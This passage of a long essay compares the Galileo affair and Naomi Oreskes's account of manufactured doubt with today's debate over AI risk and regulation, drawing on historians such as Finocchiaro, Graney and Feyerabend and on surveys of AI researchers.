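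Oreskes's rule risks being circular, because when a consensus turns out to be wrong, one can nearly always find somebody who disagreed and say that it was never a real consensus. She had earlier listed continental drift among the cases where "expert opinion turned out to be wrong", because geophysicists had been confident that continents could not move. The two statements are compatible if geophysicists agreed among themselves while other earth scientists did not, but then whether there was a consensus depends on whom one counts as the community. Her rule is most useful when an outsider could have seen the disagreement at the time, as with eugenics.

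### Essex and other critics

The mathematician Christopher Essex attacks Oreskes's whole approach in *Should we trust science?*, his review of her book. Net Zero Watch, a British group that campaigns against climate policies, published the review. Essex says the cornerstone of Oreskes's thinking is "total consensus determining truth in the natural world". He thinks that science consists of refusing to take anyone's word, as in the Royal Society's motto *nullius in verba*, and that its advances come from individuals. His best example is one that Oreskes also uses. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912 and was right that continents move, even though most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s.

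Oreskes had answered this charge years before Essex made it. In her 2007 chapter on climate change, she accepts that the scientific consensus could be wrong and says that citizens should ask whether there is any reason to think it is. She then checks the consensus against the evidence. Physicists predicted before computers existed that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and the Earth has warmed. Tree rings, ice cores and coral reefs match the thermometer readings. She checks the evidence because agreement does not make a claim true. In her view, outsiders use consensus as a stand-in because they have no independent way to look up the truth.

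Oreskes also has a reply to the example of Wegener. Harold Jeffreys, one of Britain's leading geophysicists, rejected plate tectonics, the modern theory of how continents move, until he died. He was as independent as Wegener, but he was wrong. Someone without training in geology could not have judged from their courage which of the two to believe.

Essex is right that a community can ignore a good idea for a long time, and a theory about whom outsiders should trust does little to help the person who has the idea. But scientists eventually accepted Wegener's idea because others found evidence that continents move, which is how Oreskes says science corrects itself.

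Other critics raised narrower objections in the book itself. The philosopher Marc Lange argued that appealing to experts is circular, because it takes experts to identify the experts. Oreskes replied that outsiders can check credentials and can notice, for instance, that most influential climate change deniers are not climate scientists. The psychologist Jon Krosnick pointed to the many published findings that other researchers have failed to reproduce. Oreskes answered that most of these come from single studies in psychology and biomedicine, and that she asks people to trust a consensus built on many studies.

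Her tests worked less well during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a new preface in 2021, she called the scientists behind the Great Barrington Declaration "anti-experts". The declaration opposed lockdowns and proposed protecting the elderly while younger people built up immunity. Oreskes objected that a free-market institute had hosted the meeting where the scientists wrote it. But the three were professors at Oxford, Stanford and Harvard writing about infectious disease, their own field, and they had expressed similar views before the meeting. The disease was also less than a year old when they wrote it, so scientists had settled little about it. The declaration may have been bad advice, but the three professors look more like ordinary dissenters than like the physicists of the Marshall Institute.

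### The Galileo gambit

getAbstract, a service that summarises books, quotes Oreskes as saying, "There is a difference between being suppressed and losing a debate." People who overlook the difference commit a fallacy known as the Galileo gambit, in which they infer that a claim is right because authorities reject or punish it. Galileo is a memorable example of a person whom authorities punished and who was right about the Earth's motion. The many people whom experts rejected because they were wrong are harder to remember.

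A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose that experts reject 1,000 claims, each made by a different person, and that 10 of the claims are right. Suppose also that 80% of the people who are right complain of suppression, as do 40% of the people who are wrong. Then 8 people who are right complain, and so do 396 of the 990 who are wrong. Only 8 of the 404 people who complain, or about 2%, are right.

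The complaint raises the chance that a rejected claim is right from 1% to 2%, but nearly everyone who complains is still wrong. The next table changes one invented assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Right and complaining | Wrong and complaining | Share of complainers who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 8 | 396 | 2% |
| Everyone who is right complains | 10 | 396 | 2.5% |
| 100 of the 1,000 claims are right | 80 | 360 | 18% |
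| Only 1% of those who are wrong complain | 8 | about 10 | about 45% |

A complaint of suppression is stronger evidence that a claim is true if experts often reject true claims, or if people who are wrong seldom say that they are victims. How often people who are right complain matters much less. Oreskes's history bears on the second condition. If industries and their allies have learned to present themselves as martyrs, complaints of suppression are easy to make and we learn little from them. Proof that someone had banned a claim would be better evidence of suppression, but the claim could still be false.

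Anyone in the AI debate can pose as Galileo. An accelerationist cannot show that AI is safe by pointing out that governments want to restrict it, and a researcher's warnings are not correct just because an AI company ignores them.

### What Oreskes says about AI

When the podcast turned to AI, a host recalled that employees had left OpenAI and warned about safety, and that the company had replied that it believed in a "science-based approach" to AI risk. The host thought this made the critics sound as if they had got their fears from science fiction. Oreskes did not accuse OpenAI of manufacturing doubt, but she said such phrases made her a little nervous. She would want to know who was using the phrase and what they meant by it, because it could be an excuse for delaying regulation.

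AI reminded Oreskes of the chemical industry in the early and middle twentieth century. Plastics and new drugs changed daily life, often for the better, but governments regulated many chemicals too little. She said DuPont had long known that PFAS, the long-lasting compounds often called "forever chemicals", might be harmful, and that the industry had fought to keep such information from the public. People now carry so many chemicals in their bodies that researchers struggle to work out what each one does. She called some AI companies' resistance to regulation "really scary".

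Oreskes's model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its negotiators knew that the science was incomplete, so they set dates for reviewing the evidence and allowed the rules to be tightened or loosened afterwards. Oreskes would start with the least regulation likely to work. She suggested a commission on AI safety that would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it, and she wanted AI regulators to hear from labour historians and child psychologists as well as engineers. The producers added a correction to the episode's web page, the Center for Humane Technology's *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, saying that Congress has put expiry dates in several laws but has never created a federal agency with one.

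An expiry date would address one common complaint about regulation, that rules stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. The Montreal Protocol is a harder model to copy. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and they could measure the ozone layer each year to see whether the treaty was working. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe in a comparable way. Society can also learn from mistakes only if it survives the first ones, and some AI safety advocates fear that it would not.

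### A field without a consensus

Manufacturing doubt means attacking what scientists have already established, and they have established little about catastrophic risk from AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though most wanted more work on reducing the risks. They answered in late 2023, before today's much more capable systems existed, so their views may have changed.

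Opinion is so divided that neither people who doubt AI will cause a catastrophe nor people who expect one are defying a consensus. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed fears that AI will take over. He has the expertise that Seitz lacked on climate, although he spent years working for Meta, which sells AI products. Hinton and Bengio's disagreement with him is not enough to make him a merchant of doubt.

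The AI industry also differs from the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies denied that their product was deadly, whereas in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Oreskes advises people to ask who benefits from a claim, but AI companies can benefit from opposite claims. A company can profit if the public thinks AI is harmless. It can also profit from talk of danger, as Andreessen has argued, if that leads to regulation that keeps out smaller competitors.

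The theory is more helpful on the question of who employs the experts. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it, or depend on those companies for access to their models. Their position is uncomfortably close to that of Kuykendall's imaginary tobacco researchers. If AI experts came to agree that the most advanced systems were safe, Oreskes's readers would have reason not to accept this until researchers the companies do not pay had examined the same systems and reached the same conclusion.

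## What historians dispute about the trial, and how it affects the comparison

Many people see the Galileo affair as a battle in a long war between science and religion. This picture comes largely from two nineteenth-century American writers, the chemist John William Draper and Andrew Dickson White, a founder of Cornell University. Historians call their view that science and religion are by nature at war the conflict thesis. White wrote in 1896 that interfering with science for the sake of religion had always led to "the direst evils both to religion and to science". He also thought that free investigation had always turned out for the best, however dangerous to religion it had seemed. Chau's essay on the enemies of progress makes nearly the same two claims about technology.

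Most historians of science now reject the conflict thesis, partly because of the Galileo affair. In *Trials and Tribulations of the Modern View of the Universe*, Finocchiaro points out that the Church and the scientific world were each split over whether the Earth moves. Foscarini, a friar, defended the idea, and many astronomers with no post in the Church rejected it. Galileo also denied that astronomy could conflict with Scripture, properly read. His judges insisted that it did, which put them closer to the conflict thesis than he was. Finocchiaro sees the affair as a struggle between conservatives and innovators, with churchmen and scientists on both sides.

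A religious court convicted Galileo, partly for denying that the Bible has authority over astronomy, so the trial is not the example of harmony between faith and science that John Paul II hoped to show it was. But not all later churchmen were zealots. Finocchiaro (2016), in *A Para-clerical Approach to the Galileo Affair and to Science vs. Religion*, quotes the historian John Heilbron's praise for censors who quietly declined to enforce "a ridiculous and injurious ruling".

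### Had anyone proved that the Earth moves?

Nobody had by 1633. Historians disagree about which way the evidence pointed.

The phases of Venus had ruled out Ptolemy's model but not the Tychonic system, in which Venus also circles the Sun. Galileo needed an effect that only a moving Earth could produce, and he thought he had found it in the tides. A point on the Earth's surface turns with the daily rotation and also travels round the Sun. At midnight the two motions run in the same direction, so the point moves faster than average, and at noon they run in opposite directions, so it moves more slowly. Galileo argued that these changes in speed make the seas slosh, like water in the hold of a barge that speeds up and slows down.

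This should produce one high tide a day, always at the same hour. Most coasts have two, and they come about fifty minutes later each day, in step with the Moon. Galileo attributed the second tide to the size and shape of the sea basins, and he chided Kepler for believing that the Moon influenced the tides. His mechanism is also wrong, because over a single day the Earth's motion round the Sun is very nearly steady and straight, and steady motion shared by the water and the seabed cannot make the water slosh. Galileo had explained this principle himself, noting that a passenger shut in the cabin of a smoothly sailing ship cannot tell that it is moving. Isaac Newton showed in 1687 that the gravity of the Moon and Sun causes the tides.

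Galileo's opponents had a better argument than his, and Christopher Graney of the Vatican Observatory has done much to bring it back to historians' attention. Graney (2023), in *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?*, traces it to letters that Brahe wrote to the astronomer Christoph Rothmann in 1588 and 1589. Stars look like small disks to the naked eye. If a star looks 1 arcminute wide (a sixtieth of a degree, or about a thirtieth of the Moon's width) and its yearly shift, the annual parallax, is too small to see, at less than 1 arcminute, then the star must be wider than the Earth's orbit. This is because the shift equals the angle that the orbit would span as seen from the star, so the star spans a larger angle than the orbit does from the same distance.

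The Sun gives a sense of the scale. It looks about 30 arcminutes wide from the Earth, so its diameter is about 1/115 of its distance from us:

Sun's width ÷ Sun's distance ≈ 30 arcminutes in radians ≈ 0.0087

Earth's orbit ÷ Sun's width ≈ 2 ÷ 0.0087 ≈ 230

A star of middling brightness would therefore be more than 200 times as wide as the Sun. Brahe thought the brightest stars looked two or three times wider than that star, so they would be even larger. He considered such giant stars absurd. In his own system the stars lay just beyond Saturn, at about 14,000 times the Earth's radius, so the same middling star needed to be only about twice as wide as the Earth.

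Copernicans had no good argument that the stars were smaller, so some of them defended the idea of giant stars. According to *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012), they appealed to the majesty of God, for whom no palace could be too large. Kepler agreed that every visible star was wider than the Earth's orbit. Graney (2019), in *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler*, describes how Kepler compared a mite with a 120-foot serpent in Pliny, 100,000 times as long, to show that nature allows great differences in size. Kepler also argued that a motionless Earth led to absurd speeds. If the heavens turned around it every day, Saturn would have to cover more than two million German miles an hour in Ptolemy's model, compared with 300 in Copernicus's.

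Telescopes did not help the Copernicans at first. Stars looked smaller through them but still appeared as disks. In the *Dialogue* Galileo gave the brightest ones a width of 5 arcseconds. A star as wide as the Sun would look that small if it were 360 times as far away. But at that distance, Earth's orbit would make the star appear to shift by about 19 arcminutes over the year, more than half the width of the Moon, and astronomers would have noticed.

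The objection may have affected the decree of 1616. The churchman Francesco Ingoli put it to Galileo in an essay that year, and Graney reports that Galileo believed the essay had influenced the cardinals of the Index. In 1651 the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli went through 126 arguments for and against the Earth's motion. According to Graney's *Of Mites and Men* (2018), he found two decisive, both against it. One was the size of the stars, and the other was that nobody had seen the sideways drift, now called the Coriolis effect, that a rotating Earth should give to moving bodies.

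The disks turned out to be an illusion. Light is a wave and spreads slightly when it passes through a narrow opening, so a small telescope makes even a point of light look like a disk. *On the telescopic disks of stars* (Graney and Grayson, 2010) describes how astronomers learned this over nearly two centuries. Christiaan Huygens reported in 1659 that the disks shrank when he looked through smoked glass. In 1720 Edmond Halley pointed out that bright stars vanish at once when the Moon passes in front of them, whereas a real disk 4 arcseconds wide would take several seconds to disappear. George Airy worked out the optics in 1835.

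Direct evidence that the Earth moves also came late. Finocchiaro gives the main dates:

- In 1729 James Bradley announced the aberration of starlight, which showed that the Earth travels through space.
- Between 1789 and 1792 Giambattista Guglielmini dropped weights and detected a slight eastward drift, which showed that the Earth rotates. Riccioli had been right to expect a drift, but it was too small for him to see.
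- In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured annual parallax. The shift was less than an arcsecond.
- In 1851 Léon Foucault made the rotation visible with a pendulum.

In *Reply to Chris Graney, Letter to the Editor* (2017), Finocchiaro objects that Graney replaces the myth that only dogma delayed the acceptance of Copernicus's theory with the opposite myth, that science clearly favoured a motionless Earth until the later seventeenth century. Finocchiaro argues that Galileo had the stronger case overall. His telescope had removed most of the astronomical objections, and his new physics explained why people do not feel the Earth move. Galileo also admitted that the missing parallax left the case open. Kelly finds a similar judgement in a letter of 1641, where Galileo called Copernicus's evidence insufficient and Ptolemy's worse. But Galileo was under house arrest when he dictated the letter, and the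 editor of his works thought he was being ironic.

Finocchiaro is persuasive about Ptolemy but less so about Brahe, whose system fitted the same observations and did not require giant stars. A careful astronomer in 1633 could have preferred either Copernicus's system or Brahe's.

Able people had good reasons to doubt Galileo's claim that the Earth moves. This undermines the story that only blind dogma could resist an obvious truth, which is the version most useful for insulting AI safety advocates. But it also gives accelerationists a better argument. If a claim can be true when able people have good reasons to doubt it, then authorities who punish doubtful claims will sometimes punish true ones. The same argument is a reason not to punish warnings about AI that nobody can yet prove.

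Oreskes's position becomes harder to defend. An outsider who took her advice in 1616 and asked what astronomers thought would have found many learned opponents of Galileo and no consensus in his favour. Riccioli was both an astronomer and a priest, so one cannot sort the two sides into experts and authorities. Her complaint about the physicists who doubted climate science still holds, because they disputed a much stronger body of evidence than Brahe or Riccioli did.

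### Were the judges reasonable?

In editions of *Against Method* from 1988 onwards, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend wrote that the Church's indictment of Galileo "was rational" and that the Church had kept closer to reason, as people then defined it, than Galileo had. When the Church's consultants called heliocentrism absurd in philosophy in 1616, they meant roughly what a modern scientist means by "unscientific". Feyerabend compared the idea of a moving Earth in Galileo's time to the theories of Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed in a 1950 bestseller that Venus had begun as a comet and nearly struck the Earth.

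He admired Galileo's willingness to break the rules, and was criticizing scientists who praise Galileo but demand strict proof from today's outsiders. He argued that these scientists must either accept that the consultants were right to reject heliocentrism, or accept that Galileo was right to press on without meeting strict standards and stop treating those standards as binding.

Feyerabend also defends Bellarmine's demand for a demonstration. The Church had already accepted a round Earth despite Bible passages that suggest a flat one, so it could change its reading of Scripture, but it wanted proof first. Universities similarly wait before they put a new theory into their courses. The physicist and historian Pierre Duhem had said earlier that logic was on Bellarmine's side. Feyerabend adds the moral point that the Church was protecting people's way of life from specialists with a narrow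 view of the world.

Finocchiaro replies that this last point conflates two principles. The first, which Galileo would have accepted, is that political leaders should consider human values when they decide how to use what experts tell them. The second is that scientists should consider human values when they decide whether a theory is true. Galileo rejected this, rightly in Finocchiaro's view, since it amounts to calling a theory false because it is harmful. Finocchiaro thinks Galileo and Bellarmine really disagreed about who the experts were, and in particular whether theologians counted as experts on astronomy.

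Even if Feyerabend is right that heliocentrism lacked proof, that did not justify everything the Church did. Bellarmine's letter gives a reason to call the theory unproved, but the cardinals of 1616 declared it false, and those of 1633 made Galileo kneel and renounce it. A university that leaves a new theory out of its courses does not require anyone to swear that the theory is wrong.

Feyerabend says Galileo was free to teach heliocentrism as a hypothesis, but "hypothesis" could mean either a device for calculating where the planets will appear or a claim that might be true and needs testing. Finocchiaro explains that Galileo's enemies objected because the *Dialogue* treated the Earth's motion as a real possibility. Calculation alone could not produce the demonstration Bellarmine had asked for.

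Feyerabend answers complaints about the punishment by saying that the age was cruel, that the court was fairly mild with Galileo and that modern states also silence people, through military secrecy and control of money. This is all true, but it does not show that the abjuration was reasonable. Kelly criticises the court by the Church's own law rather than by modern standards. That law required a court to tell the accused the charges and left secret beliefs to the confessional. But Urban told the Tuscan ambassador that giving out a list of charges was not the Inquisition's custom. Kelly thinks that if Galileo had refused the plea bargain and had a proper defence, the prosecutor would have struggled to prove the case.

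Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger quoted Feyerabend's defence of the Church around 1990 as a sign of how far modern people had lost confidence in science, and called it foolish to build a defence of the faith on such views. Many readers took the quotation for his own opinion. In January 2008, as Pope Benedict XVI, he cancelled a speech at the University of Rome after protests by physicists and others who were offended partly by the view they thought he held.

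Both sides of the AI debate ask for proof, as Bellarmine did. AI safety advocates want developers to show that a system is safe, and accelerationists want safety advocates to show that the danger is real. Someone who cannot meet such a demand may still be right, so the demand is a way of deciding what to do in the meantime. By Finocchiaro's distinction, a government that limits how people use AI because it values their safety is applying the principle that Galileo could accept. It would be closer to the Inquisition if it ruled on whether AI is dangerous and made researchers agree.

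The dispute supports Oreskes's argument more. A tobacco company that demanded certainty before accepting that smoking kills was using Bellarmine's standard, or a stricter one, while its defenders posed as Galileo. Those defenders also faced nothing like Galileo's forced recantation.

### What drove the trial?

The simplest explanation is that Copernicanism conflicted with Church doctrine. The philosopher Ernan McMullin (2006) thinks that the Church would probably not have condemned Copernicus if the biblical writers had never mentioned the Sun's motion or the Earth's stability. A charge of heresy would then have needed a completely different argument, and the sources contain hardly a hint of one. This is a strong account of the events of 1616, but it is less helpful for explaining those of 1632, when the doctrine had been the same for sixteen years and a friend of Galileo's was pope.

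Mario Biagioli argues in *Galileo, Courtier* that Galileo built both his career and his science around the demands of patronage. Galileo had left a university post to become philosopher and chief mathematician to the Grand Duke of Tuscany, and Urban's favour mattered as much to him in Rome. SHiPS Resource Center's *The Trial of Galileo* explains Biagioli's theory that a prince could display his power by casting out a favourite, but had to accuse him of something unforgivable, such as betrayal, to avoid looking arbitrary. Galileo's breach of the orders of 1616 gave Urban an accusation of that kind.

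Urban also had political reasons to look firm. In March 1632 Cardinal Gaspare Borgia, speaking for Spain, accused him in front of the other cardinals of failing to defend Catholics in the Thirty Years' War. Later that year Urban sent away Giovanni Ciampoli, a papal secretary who had helped Galileo get his licence. The SHiPS Resource Center suggests that Ciampoli's fall parallels Galileo's. The *Dialogue* came at a bad time, and in it Galileo had given the pope's favourite argument, about God's unlimited power, to Simplicio, the character who loses most of the debates.

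Thomas Mayer puts more weight on the law. In *The Roman Inquisition's precept to Galileo (1616)*, Mayer (2009) says the injunction of 1616 set off the second trial. In a later book he defended the injunction as legitimate. The pope's condition was that Galileo first refuse the warning, and Mayer read this loosely enough to include "looking grumpy". He also doubted that the Latin phrase usually translated "immediately thereafter" must mean the commissary gave Galileo no time to respond.

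Finocchiaro reviewed Mayer's *The Roman Inquisition* in *Reviews in History* and found these readings arbitrary. He accepts that scholars had disproved some of the boldest theories about the injunction as early as the 1870s, including versions of the claim that the record was forged. But he objects that Mayer dismisses Bellarmine's report and certificate, which both conflict with the record. Even Mayer conceded that the trial involved "legal improprieties" and blamed Urban above all.

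These explanations conflict less than their proponents suggest, because each explains a different part of the affair. Doctrine explains why defending heliocentrism was an offence. The injunction explains how officials could reopen the case and set aside a printing licence that their own censors had granted, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Galileo was not convicted of disobedience. Court politics best explains the severity of the response. Urban could have had the *Dialogue* corrected, as the cardinals had done with Copernicus's book, but he chose a trial. But the evidence for his motives is mostly circumstantial, and Biagioli's theory explains little about 1616, when Urban was only one cardinal among several.

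Accelerationists can take a warning from this that does not depend on religion. Rulers with the power to suppress a book or withdraw an AI model may use it for reasons unrelated to the danger they cite. That is no reason to think the people who first raised the danger were insincere or wrong.

Biagioli's account of Galileo also complicates Oreskes's contrast between a martyr for the truth and physicists on the side of powerful corporations. Galileo had powerful friends too. He lived on a grand duke's salary and named the moons of Jupiter after the duke's family. This patronage did not make him wrong about the Earth. Critics likewise have to examine what a company-backed scientist says about AI, because the company's support does not by itself make the scientist wrong.
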